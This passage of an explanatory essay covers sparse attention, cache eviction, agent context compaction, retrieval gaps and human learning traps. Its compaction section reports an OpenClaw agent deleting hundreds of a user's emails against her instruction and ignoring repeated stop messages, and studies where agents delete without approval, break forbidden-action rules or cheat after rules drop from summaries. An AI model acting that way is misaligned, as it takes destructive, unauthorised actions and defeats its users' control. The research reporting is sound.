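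In the second, sparse stage, the indexer's feedback is contingent on which tokens it selects. Suppose full attention would weight a token heavily, but the indexer ranks it 2,049th, just too low to be selected. During the warm-up, this counts as an error. In the sparse stage, the main model never reads the token, and the indexer's loss excludes it. Only the warm-up, which uses about 0.2% of the training tokens, directly corrects such omissions. The indexer does have an advantage over a bandit learner that has to try each arm separately. Because it scores all tokens with the same weights, what it learns from selected tokens can also improve its scores for similar ones it would have missed. But a kind of token that it almost never selects could stay neglected for a long time.

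### What the indexer might miss

The available evidence is mostly about the model's answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports benchmark results about the same as those of the previous model, which used full attention. The sparse version scored four points higher on one independent test of long documents, with questions that were new to the model. These results make frequent, serious omissions unlikely on ordinary long documents. They don't show how often the indexer finds the tokens that full attention would have used, or how that changes on unfamiliar kinds of input.

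An experiment on much smaller models gives some reason for concern. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) trained transformers to look up made-up records, so he knew which records determined each answer. In the hardest task, the question named one record, which pointed to a second, which pointed to a third containing the answer. He then trained small selectors to keep 3 of the 32 blocks of text and hide the rest.

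Selectors that imitated a transformer's attention at the final step were right between 36% and 98% of the time, depending on which of four transformers they imitated. All four transformers solved the task almost perfectly with the full text. The selector for one of them always kept the first and last records and never the middle one, because the transformer had processed the middle record at an earlier step and gave it little attention when producing the answer. Selectors trained on the records that determined the answer were right at least 99% of the time.

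Imitation also did relatively worse on unfamiliar input. When the task was to find a single record in a text of the usual length, selectors trained by imitation scored 96% and the other kind scored 99%. On texts four times as long as any in training, they scored 62% and 73%, respectively.

These selectors chose once for the whole calculation, as eviction does. When Allchin used attention to choose again for each token and layer, with the full text still available, accuracy on the three-record task rose to between 94% and 100%. This is good evidence that skipping text is better than deleting it, since the same imperfect signal did far less damage when each choice was temporary. However, a trained imitation of attention, like DeepSeek's indexer, might do worse.

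Adding up attention over all heads, as DeepSeek does to train its indexer, can also make a token that is vital to one head look unimportant. Jo, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Sparse Attention* that heads in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B ranked tokens quite differently. Allchin found that in larger pretrained models, attention pooled over heads missed the chain of records in a task the models could solve, while well-chosen single heads picked out most of the chain.

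Some tasks need many tokens at once, so a fixed limit on how many attention can read may exclude relevant ones even if the ranking is perfect. Dehghankar and Asudeh (2026), in *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, asked a model to add up a list of numbers. Removing the cache entry for one number increased the error much more than removing an irrelevant entry. When they let attention read only a fixed number of entries, the error rose sharply as the list got longer. They also found that during long reasoning, attention was broad when the model planned or backtracked and narrow when it did local calculations, so no single limit suits every step.

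DeepSeek's limit of 2,048 is more than enough for many tasks, and a model can often work around it. For example, a model may correctly sum 3,000 numbers by writing down a running total, because each addition needs only a few entries. Different layers can also read different tokens. But a question that requires comparing thousands of items in a single step would be harder to divide.

Dehghankar and Asudeh propose replacing the fixed number with a threshold. Their index, Louver, finds every key k whose product with the current query, q · k, is at least τ. To avoid checking all keys, it puts similar ones into groups and encloses each group in a ball. For a ball with centre c and radius r, no key inside can score higher than

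q · c + r · ‖q‖

where ‖q‖ is the length of the query. If this is below τ, the system can safely skip the whole group. Louver's version applies this idea to separate parts of the keys and then checks the remaining candidates exactly. It guarantees that no key above the threshold is missed, which DeepSeek's indexer does not. The guarantee is only as good as the threshold and the attention scores, though. If the model itself gives a vital token a low score, Louver will skip it too.

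### The costs of keeping everything

The strongest reason to delete cache entries is to save memory. DeepSeek's method reduces reading, but the stored entries still take up space. A system can move part of the cache from the graphics processor's memory to cheaper storage and fetch entries when it needs them, though this is slower. It can also keep only the text. At about four characters per token, 131,072 tokens of English take up roughly half a megabyte, about 1/80,000 of the 42.9 GB cache. As long as the text survives, the system can undo an eviction by rereading the text, which is how SnapKV stayed accurate on SQuAD. However, rereading takes time, and something has to trigger it. The toy example shows why that trigger may be missing, since attention looks normal after the relevant entry is gone.

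Selection itself takes computation. DeepSeek's indexer scores every past token for each new one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the indexer's work. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a model with 30 billion parameters. Reading a prompt of 200,000 tokens took 19.5 seconds with all the indexers and 10.7 seconds with three quarters of them removed. If the indexers all take equally long, they accounted for about 60% of the original time, compared with roughly 30% for a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

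Bai and colleagues could remove so many indexers because neighbouring layers choose 70% to 100% of the same tokens, so most layers can reuse an earlier layer's selection. They chose which indexers to keep by testing the effect on prediction errors, and the model's benchmark scores hardly changed. Sharing selections does remove some protection, because a token that one indexer misses is now unavailable to several layers in a row. Jo and colleagues found that the overlap between layers falls quickly with distance, which limits how many layers can safely share one selection.

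Critics also argue that irrelevant material distracts a model, so a smaller cache can give better answers. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) provides some support for this. Its method, PRKV, ranks tokens by applying PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, to the pattern of attention between tokens. PRKV's average scores on LongBench are shown below.

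| Share of the cache deleted | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.4 | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 48.6 | 48.9 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 48.9 | 47.5 |
| 75% | 44.4 | 46.3 | 43.3 |
| 90% | 36.9 | 37.6 | 35.8 |

Deleting up to half of the cache improved two of the three models by one or two points. Gemma got worse at every deletion level, and all three models scored much lower when 90% was deleted. SnapKV, tested the same way, never improved any model's average score, so the benefit depends on what a method deletes. Jo and colleagues also expected their token-skipping method to reduce distraction, but it left Llama's average on RULER almost unchanged (87.02 against 87.01).

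Distraction is clearest in Allchin's longest texts. His transformers found the right record 32% of the time with everything visible, and 62% or 73% of the time, depending on the selector, with nine tenths of the text hidden. This is a strong reason not to read everything at once, but it doesn't favour deletion, because the selectors only masked the irrelevant records and left the full text available for the next question.

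## Building the context afresh for each task

People who favour *context construction* argue that nobody can decide in advance what is relevant, because it depends on what the agent is doing. They would keep most material outside the model, in files and databases, and have the agent choose what to read for each step. In the factory, an agent asked which sensor predicts faults searches the maintenance records for faults. If the user then asks what the mechanic replaced, the agent searches again and finds the gearbox entry.

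Building the context afresh works best when somebody announces the change. If the owner of the apple sorter starts asking about bruises, an agent that chooses its inputs for each request has no old filter to unlearn.

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the engineer's problem as getting the most use out of a limited number of tokens. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish static context, which takes up space in every session, from dynamic context, which takes up space only in the steps that need it.

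### What goes into the context

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines most of the available techniques. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes an example session in which a user asks for a fix to a login bug. Before the request arrives, Claude Code has loaded its general instructions, a file of project rules and the start of its notes from earlier sessions. It then opens four source files and searches the code for a keyword. Some other rules load only when it opens a file they apply to. For a follow-up task, it starts a second agent with a separate context, which reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token answer. The session ends with compaction.

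| Technique | Who or what judges relevance | When |
|---|---|---|
| Search and retrieval | The agent writes the query, and a search program picks the results | During the step that needs them |
| Rules in files | The person who writes them | Before the session |
| Notes outside the context | The agent | When it writes the note, and again when it decides whether to open it |
| A second agent | The second agent | When it writes its answer |
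| Compaction | The model that writes the summary | When the context is nearly full, before the next request |
| Pinned instructions | The person or program that marks them | Usually when the user gives the instruction |

Search selects information after the agent knows what the step requires, but compaction selects it earlier and so can drop something that the next request will need. An agent could avoid this by summarising its full history again for every request. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that summarising 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would bring the cost of each request to about $13, and writing the summary alone would take 26 minutes. Most agents therefore keep the full history in storage but work from the latest summary, and each new summary builds on the one before.

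### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, reported that an agent had deleted her emails against her instructions. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work unattended in its user's accounts, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her post and described her screenshot, in which she tells the agent three times to stop and it carries on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

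This explanation comes from Yue, who wrote that the workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop.

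If her account is right, the test inbox never triggered compaction, the part of the system that failed. Compaction is a relevance filter that runs only when the context is nearly full, so weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were no evidence of how well it would work.

### How much compaction loses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the compaction prompt that OpenClaw uses. The agent had to suggest deletions and wait for approval. It never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

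The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions, although the prompt has a section for the user's constraints. Losing the instruction made deletions much more likely. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the other 25 (8%). When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The rest of the summary may have contributed to these deletions, since in one session it described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

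Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a *side constraint*, meaning a requirement or preference from the user that governs how the system does a task and continues to apply in later steps. Removing it doesn't change the task's goal. They wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, normally in the user's first message. This gave 750 test cases per compaction method in each of three settings (chat, tool use and research).

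On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints. Two simple methods that don't write summaries kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini, which Wang and colleagues tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. Retention was higher with shorter histories, reaching about 90% in the tool-use setting at 10,000 tokens. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 user-written constraints taken from reports of software problems.

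To measure the effect on behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave a model two possible responses, only one of which complied with the constraint. After ordinary compaction, the model chose the compliant response about 54% of the time in each setting, close to chance. When they added the constraint after the summary, it chose the compliant response 94% to 98% of the time.

### Why task scores barely change

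Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They gave agents three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. They forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, each scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 for reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. The experiments covered only three papers and two programs, and the training results were too variable to support a conclusion.

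Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and giving the file's location in the summary, so that the agent could still look up any detail. On the research papers, this made little difference to the two models with larger windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. None of the methods consistently beat a plain summary. The agents could already reread their own working files, and a saved history helps only if the agent chooses to look something up in it.

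Constraints did disappear, however. The task of rebuilding a program came with three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a rule is missing from a summary, the next one has nothing to copy it from. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started.

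The same paper examines 44 real programming sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could do or change.

Both papers can be right because they mostly measure different things. A benchmark score depends on the agent knowing the goal and the state of the work, most of which it can recover by reading its files. A ban on using the internet may exist only in the conversation, and breaking it may raise the score. Scores can therefore stay level while the agent loses its rules.

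The gap between 17% and 81% has other causes too. Many of the 269 constraints describe what to build, while Wang and colleagues count only instructions that leave the goal unchanged. But the real sessions also kept nearly two thirds of the instructions about how to work, so this difference can't fully explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also mostly tested open-weight models with smaller context windows, and usually stated the constraint only once, at the start of a long history. Yue's instruction to wait was of the more vulnerable kind, because it limited what the agent could do and a summary could omit it and still describe the task well.

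### Pinning instructions

*Pinning* keeps an instruction out of the text that compaction rewrites and puts it back word for word afterwards. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with seven models in simulated sessions where a rule forbade something the model was later asked to do, such as emailing someone outside the company. The models never broke the rule while it was still in the full context. After compaction, they broke it 38% of the time if the summary had dropped it and never if the summary had kept it. Pinning took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero for all seven models. It also worked when the relevant rule was among 15 irrelevant ones, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

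Wang and colleagues use a small language model to decide what to pin. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds any side constraints to a list, which the system attaches to every later summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the constraints and raised the share of compliant responses from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Telling the summarising model to preserve constraints helped much less, leaving retention below 40% in the chat setting. The separate model has an easier task because it only has to recognise a lasting instruction, while a summariser must weigh that instruction against everything else the agent needs to continue.

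Chen acknowledges that pinning works only for rules that somebody can quote. If a manager rejects three drafts for being too informal, the agent may infer a preference that no message states. Pinning also misses facts, which is a larger gap. The news that a mechanic has replaced the gearbox isn't an instruction, so a program looking for constraints wouldn't pick it out, even if the replacement later turns out to explain the faults.

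Saving information in files gives similar protection. Claude Code reloads a project's main rules file after compaction, but Anthropic warns that rules tied to particular files are lost when the conversation is summarized. Claude Code also rereads up to five of the most recently modified files, so a file that the agent read long ago and never changed is less likely to return to the context. According to AAIF's *Agent memory*, OpenClaw can prompt the agent to save important information to files before compaction, so the agent has to judge what will be important.

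VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, written by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, recommends putting lasting rules in files, but adds that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and that real safety requires permission checks. A mail program that blocks every deletion until the user approves it would protect the inbox no matter what the agent had forgotten. This check needs no space in the context, but it covers only actions that someone thought to restrict.

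### What a summary cannot keep

Tirmazi and colleagues study the limits of compaction mathematically, as a game in which an agent has a collection of facts and can keep only a limited amount. In the *Context Selection Game*, it may keep only some of the original items, while in the *Context Generation Game*, it may write any message that fits within the limit. The agent sees the question only afterwards and must answer it from what it kept.

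The main result connects the second game to one-way communication, a long-studied problem. Alice, who knows the facts, sends a single message to Bob, who must use it to answer a question she hasn't seen. For any set of questions and any permitted error rate, the shortest sufficient summary is exactly as long as Alice's shortest sufficient message. This is because the summariser does Alice's job and the model that reads the summary does Bob's, so a solution to either problem also solves the other. Known lower limits on the length of Alice's message therefore apply to every summary, however capable the model that writes it.

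One of their examples is an agent that records which software packages a program uses. Suppose it uses 1,024 of 1,048,576 possible packages, and somebody later asks whether it uses one that has a newly discovered security flaw. Because any package might turn out to be the flawed one, a summary that always gives the right answer must identify the entire set. This takes at least

1,024 · log₂(1,048,576 / 1,024) = 10,240 bits

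which is half the length of a plain list. If the agent had known the question before compaction, one bit would have been enough to record yes or no.

A freely written message can still be more compact than a selection. For example, a message can record which of 1,024 known items are present by using one bit per item, or 1,024 bits in total, while keeping the items themselves can take 10,240 bits.

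Deployed systems may fall well short of what is possible. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it to about 14,000 bits. They stated in the prompt that the model would later be asked only whether particular addresses had been on the list. The summaries mostly described the kinds of address on the list, and the model's answers were wrong 51% to 56% of the time, no better than guessing. With the whole list still in the context, it was wrong 2% of the time. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for storing a set approximately, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size. This was one model on an unusual task, and a summary can do much better when later questions are predictable.

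### Retrieval and its blind spot

If a summary can't keep every detail, an agent can leave the details in storage and search for them. A common method turns each stored note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar topics get similar numbers. It does the same with the query and returns the notes whose numbers are closest. The search selects notes before the model sees them, so the model can't identify a connection that the search missed.

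*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds, so a search for macarons may not find the allergy. The researchers built 125 tasks of this kind, hid the relevant fact for each in a long series of conversations, and tested whether GPT-5-mini took it into account.

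| How the model could get the fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The fact was already in the context | 84.0% |
| A profile of the user was always in the context | 68.8% |
| Best result from six memory systems | 14.4% |
| Agent allowed up to fifteen search steps (one of the six) | 4.8% or 7.2%, depending on the embedding |

The memory systems found the same facts in up to 100% of cases when asked directly, so asking an agent what it remembers is a poor test of whether it will use the information. A larger embedding brought the needed fact into the context more often, but never in more than 12% of tasks for any of the six systems.

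These figures don't measure how often retrieval fails in ordinary use. Li and colleagues removed 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the query too closely. They kept only tasks where similarity doesn't help find the fact, and these cases matter most for newly relevant features.

Troubleshooting has the same problem. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that similarity search finds notes that look like the current problem, but the cause may be an older event described in different words. In the factory, a search for unexplained faults might return earlier fault reports and miss the note about the gearbox. The survey suggests storing each note with a link to the event that led to it, so a search can follow causes as well as similarities. The agent would still have to guess those links when it writes the notes.

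Another approach stores a reminder together with the situation that should trigger it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) tests this on agents meant to offer help at the right moment without being asked. With Claude Haiku 4.5, several systems that retrieved past information did worse on one benchmark than using no memory. The paper's own method, which stores intentions with the evidence for them and acts when current conditions call for it, scored best with all three models in the main comparison. This approach suits needs that somebody can foresee, such as checking for allergies before suggesting food, but nobody had a reason to attach a reminder to sensor 58 before the mechanic's visit.

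An agent that reads only what its queries return receives contingent feedback. If it never asks about sensor 58, all its results can be relevant to its questions without containing the answer. As a form of background monitoring, it could routinely make some queries that don't depend on what it currently suspects. For example, it could start every investigation by asking what has recently changed in the machine. That would probably find the gearbox, though the model would still have to act on it.

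## Can a filter discover what it is leaving out?

People who filter hard and people who wait for surprise both rely on errors to reveal what a filter has left out. Supporters of background monitoring reply that the filter can keep those errors from appearing. The Garivier-Moulines bound supports this claim for bandits, and experiments with people test it for features.

### How a false belief maintains itself

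A learner's belief about which features matter directs its attention and influences its choices. Its choices determine which outcomes it sees, and its attention determines which features it connects with those outcomes. The resulting observations fit the belief, so the learner has no reason to revise it.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a learning trap as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. They had described a version caused by selective attention three years earlier, in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*. In their task, people decide whether to approach each of a series of cartoon bees, gaining points if the bee is friendly and losing them if it is dangerous. A bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and single wings.

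Suppose a person approaches a bee with two legs and single wings, and it stings. Whether they then avoid a bee with two legs and double wings depends on how similar the two seem. The model Rich and Gureckis used calculates this as

similarity = exp(−c · Σᵢ αᵢ · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is 1 if the bees differ in feature i and 0 otherwise, αᵢ is the attention to feature i, and c sets how quickly similarity falls as differences add up. This example uses c = 5, which is close to the average of 5.4 that Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024) estimated from people's choices in *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps*. With attention divided equally between legs and wings (0.5 each), the similarity is about 0.08, so the sting is weak evidence about the double-winged bee. With 0.9 on legs and 0.1 on wings, the similarity is 0.61. With all attention on legs, it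 is 1, and the model treats the two bees as identical.

A person who attends only to legs will therefore avoid both kinds of bee. Avoiding a bee always earns zero points, as the person expects, so there is no prediction error and the person never learns that the double-winged bees were friendly.

### A rule change that trapped people don't see

In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) added a distribution shift to this task. They recruited 214 adults online. The eight different bees had two or six legs, single or double wings, and a striped or spotted body. Two of these features determined whether a bee was dangerous, and the third was irrelevant. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, approaching a dangerous one lost 3, and avoiding a bee earned nothing.

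Half of the participants received contingent feedback. The other half also learned what would have happened with the bees they avoided. Each block of 16 trials contained 12 friendly bees and 4 dangerous ones. After block 4 of 10, the rule changed without warning. For example, if bees with two legs and single wings had been dangerous, the dangerous bees now had two legs and double wings.

The effect on a person's score depended on the rule they were already using. The points below follow from the payoffs in this example, for someone who applies the old rule perfectly and doesn't adapt. The last column gives results from the group with contingent feedback.

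| Rule before the change | Points per block before | Points per block after | Share who noticed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all two-legged bees | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Avoid all single-winged bees | 8 | −8 | 67% |
| Avoid only two-legged bees with single wings | 12 | −4 | 69% |

People who avoided all two-legged bees approached only six-legged ones, which were friendly before and after the change. They never got stung, and they earned the same 8 points per block as before, although the best possible score was 12. Of these 21 people, 19 kept their old rule to the end and never learned the new one. None of the 21 reported noticing a change.

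The first two rows are a fair comparison because both groups had settled on a single feature and the experimenters' program randomly chose which feature would change. Chance therefore decided whether the change affected the bees they approached. This is good evidence that the lack of errors kept the trapped group from learning the new rule. The comparison with people who had learned the full rule is weaker. Their odds of learning the new rule were eight times those of the trapped group, but they may have been better learners or more willing to explore.

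Noticing a change also wasn't enough to work out the new rule. Most people who had avoided single-winged bees gave up that rule once they started getting stung, but most still hadn't found the new one by the end. When people received feedback on every bee, over 60% eventually learned the new rule.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 102 new participants contingent feedback and told them that the features of dangerous bees could change once during the task. The warning helped people who already knew the full rule, and 94% of them noticed the change. It didn't help those whose simple rule kept them away from the changed bees. At the end, 93% of this group were still using a one-feature rule, and only one person had noticed anything. The group was small and the estimate is very uncertain, so a modest benefit is possible, though a large one is unlikely.

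Exploring would have raised the person's score, because approaching one two-legged bee of each wing type loses 2 points in total and the correct rule then earns 4 more points in every block. But the person would also have had to look at the wings. Someone who tried several two-legged bees and attended only to their legs would find that half of them stung, lose a point per bee on average, and correctly conclude that two-legged bees as a group aren't worth approaching. Background monitoring can fail in the same way if a system samples the options it usually avoids but doesn't record the features that distinguish them.

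### Ignoring a feature despite full feedback

Eye-tracking studies show that people often fail to find a newly relevant feature quickly even when they are always told the right answer, so missing outcomes can't be the only problem.

*Predicting Learned Inattention from Attentional Selectivity and Optimization* (2019) describes an experiment by Hoffman and Rehder (2010) in which people learned about objects with three features. The classification group learned to name an object's category from its features. The inference group saw the category and all but one feature, and learned to predict the missing one. At first only feature 1 distinguished the categories. The experimenters then introduced two new categories that differed only in feature 2, and later two more that differed only in feature 3.

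Classifying rewards people for looking only at the feature that identifies the category, while inference may require any of the three features. When the relevant feature changed, the people who had learned by classifying had more trouble with the new categories. They were also much less likely to look at the feature they now needed than at the start of the experiment, before they had learned it was irrelevant.

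The 2019 paper then reports a new experiment with 38 adults, who sorted imaginary creatures into two categories. One feature, such as the tail, always identified the category. Five others each did so 80% of the time, and a seventh was the same on every creature. After the participants learned the categories, the first feature became constant and the seventh always identified the category. During training, participants were told the correct category after every answer, before and after this swap.

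Participants spent 2.8% of their looking time on the seventh feature during the first stage. After the swap they quickly stopped looking at the tail, so they had clearly noticed that something was wrong. But they turned to the five imperfect features, and did not look more at the new perfect one over the 30 training trials. Their training accuracy was 77%, compared with 92% before the swap. In a later test with creatures whose perfect feature pointed to one category and whose imperfect features pointed to the other, participants followed the perfect feature 37% of the time, down from 88% before the swap.

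These people made errors, received full feedback and had the feature on the screen in front of them. They also had a fairly good alternative, since using any one of the five imperfect features would give the right answer four times out of five. The design may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the instructions described the other six features but not the seventh, the feedback named useful features only before the swap, and thirty trials is a short time to recover.

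Errors make people look again, but not necessarily at what they have been ignoring. Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback during category learning*, analysed eye movements from six experimental datasets. People looked at the object more during feedback after a mistake, but still mostly at task-relevant features. Over time, they increasingly skipped the feedback. In one experiment from another collection of eye-tracking studies, *Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization*, people kept narrowing their attention well after they had stopped making errors, which suggests that a filter can become stricter even when there are no errors to test it.

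### What children notice and adults miss

Young children are a natural comparison because they attend more broadly than adults. Neuroscience News' *Young Kids Avoid One Learning Trap That Often Snares Adults* reports a study by Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky (2023) in which four-year-olds and adults learned categories. The useful and useless features then swapped roles without warning, and adults were more likely than children to ignore the feature that had become highly relevant. The more selectively a person had looked during learning, the more likely they were to miss important information later. The children's broad attention protected them from this, but they learned more slowly and less efficiently.

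Children also take more risks to find out what avoided options are like. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) gave children and adults a task with a learning trap. Preschoolers and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the environment better.

*The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* (Stein and Pollak, 2026) reports that children's attention narrows between the ages of five and eight. Stein and Pollak asked 180 children aged five to ten to work out how a cartoon alien was feeling from its face and surroundings. With age, the children relied more on the single most reliable cue and less on all the cues together. Stein and Pollak suggest that children gain efficiency and lose flexibility, but their experiment didn't include a change that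 would have tested flexibility.

The four-year-olds' results can be used to support either monitoring or filtering. Spreading attention widely worked for the children after the change, but they learned more slowly before it. Whether the later benefit outweighs the slower learning depends on how often the environment changes, as in the factory calculation.

### Seaweed farmers who didn't know the size of their pods

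Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, found a costly case of neglect outside the laboratory, among seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers had been growing seaweed for 18 years on average. A farmer cuts raw seaweed into pieces called pods, ties them to lines in shallow water and harvests them after 35 to 40 days. Pod size and spacing can both affect the yield.

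When the researchers surveyed 489 farmers, nearly all could say how far apart their lines were and what distance between pods was best. But 86% couldn't say how big their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess what size was best.

The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers. In 65 of these trials, the farmer cut pods as usual, and the team sorted them into small, medium and large, then planted each size on separate lines. In the other 52, the team planted pods of set weights from a wider range and also tested two planting distances. The typical farmer in the first group could have earned an estimated 7% more by always using the best of the sizes they already cut, and in the second group an estimated 38% more by switching to the best weight tested. Most farmers already used the better of the two distances.

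The farmers helped with the planting and weighing, or watched, and had access to all the raw results. Afterwards, their pod sizes hadn't changed measurably compared with a control group's. The researchers then gave each farmer a short table showing which size had yielded most on their own plot, and discussed it with them. Two months later, these farmers were using pods about 7 grams heavier than the control group's, a difference of about 7% of the usual weight.

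That increase falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and it came mainly from the farmers whose own pods the team had sorted. The difference between the effect of the trial alone and the effect after the summary is much clearer. But the farmers knew that a summary was coming, so they had less reason to study the raw results. The summary also told them which size was best, so they may have been following advice. Hanna and colleagues think advice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only about 10% of farmers had said they would change their methods if the government or a charity recommended it.

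Two other explanations fit less well. The farmers could evidently handle numbers, since they had found a good distance between pods. The differences in size were also large enough to see. The pods that a single farmer cut typically varied by 39 grams, over a third of the average weight.

The experiment shows that people can ignore an important feature for years while their own work keeps producing the data that would correct them. Pod size had mattered all along, so there was no distribution shift, and the experiment doesn't show how farmers respond when a feature becomes relevant.

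Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which a farmer decides what to attend to on the basis of prior beliefs. In simplified form, the farmer tracks a feature only if

π · G > e

where π is the probability the farmer gives to the feature mattering, G is the gain they would expect if it did, and e is the effort of tracking it. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 5% chance that pod size matters, that it would be worth 10% of income if it did, and that tracking it takes effort worth 1% of income. The expected gain is 0.5%, so the farmer ignores pod size. If the true gain is 38%, the farmer loses that much every season. The poor harvests don't change π, because a farmer who hasn't noted the pod sizes can't connect them with the yields. The distance between pods is still visible at harvest, but their original size is not.

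The loss in this model can be far larger than the effort of attending. That can't happen in models of rational inattention, where people already know what each feature is worth.

### Missing feedback, narrow attention or a taste for simple rules

Learning traps have at least three possible causes. The learner may lack feedback about the options it avoids. It may have the feedback but not attend to the feature that would explain it. Or people may prefer rules with one feature to rules with two. These causes call for different remedies.

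In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) varied two of the possible influences. They gave 456 people a version of the bee task without a rule change. Some received feedback on every bee, and others only on bees they approached. The order of the first 24 bees also varied. In one order, people met a dangerous bee before they had seen all the friendly kinds, which made a single feature look sufficient. Another order showed every friendly kind first. The table gives the share of people using a one-feature rule in the final test.

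| Order of the first bees | Feedback on every bee | Feedback only on approached bees |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 21% |
| One feature looks sufficient | 8% | 43% |
| All friendly kinds come first | 4% | 29% |

A preference for simple rules can't explain these results by itself. The correct rule was equally complicated in both columns, but with full feedback few people settled for one feature. A lack of feedback can't fully explain the results either, since everyone in the right-hand column had the same kind of feedback and the misleading order still doubled the number of traps. The model's estimates suggest that this order narrowed people's attention to one feature.

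Attention and belief are hard to separate because each influences the other, as the same group warned in 2024. A person may look only at legs because they believe that only legs matter. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* reports two experiments on this problem, with 324 people. In the first, eye tracking confirmed that trapped people looked mainly at one feature. In the second, the experimenters made some features more eye-catching than others, which affected how many people fell into a trap. The second experiment is better evidence that attention is a cause of the traps, because the experimenters changed what drew people's eyes rather than what they believed.

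Attending broadly doesn't guarantee success. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants followed neither the correct rule nor a simple one. They were estimated to spread their attention about as widely as people who had learned the correct rule, but they often failed to learn which combinations were dangerous. With contingent feedback, they finished with an average of 85 points, compared with 98 for people using a one-feature rule and 123 for those using the correct rule. A simple rule is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who can't find the correct one.

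Payoffs also affect whether people fall into a trap. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) that reversed the payoffs, so that approaching three kinds of bee lost 1 point and approaching the fourth earned 3, and far fewer people fell into one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of large losses, but the reversal also changes which mistakes a simple rule makes. The best one-feature rule now leads people to approach some bees that lose them points, and they see those losses, whereas under the original payoffs it leads them to avoid some friendly bees, and they never learn that those bees were friendly.

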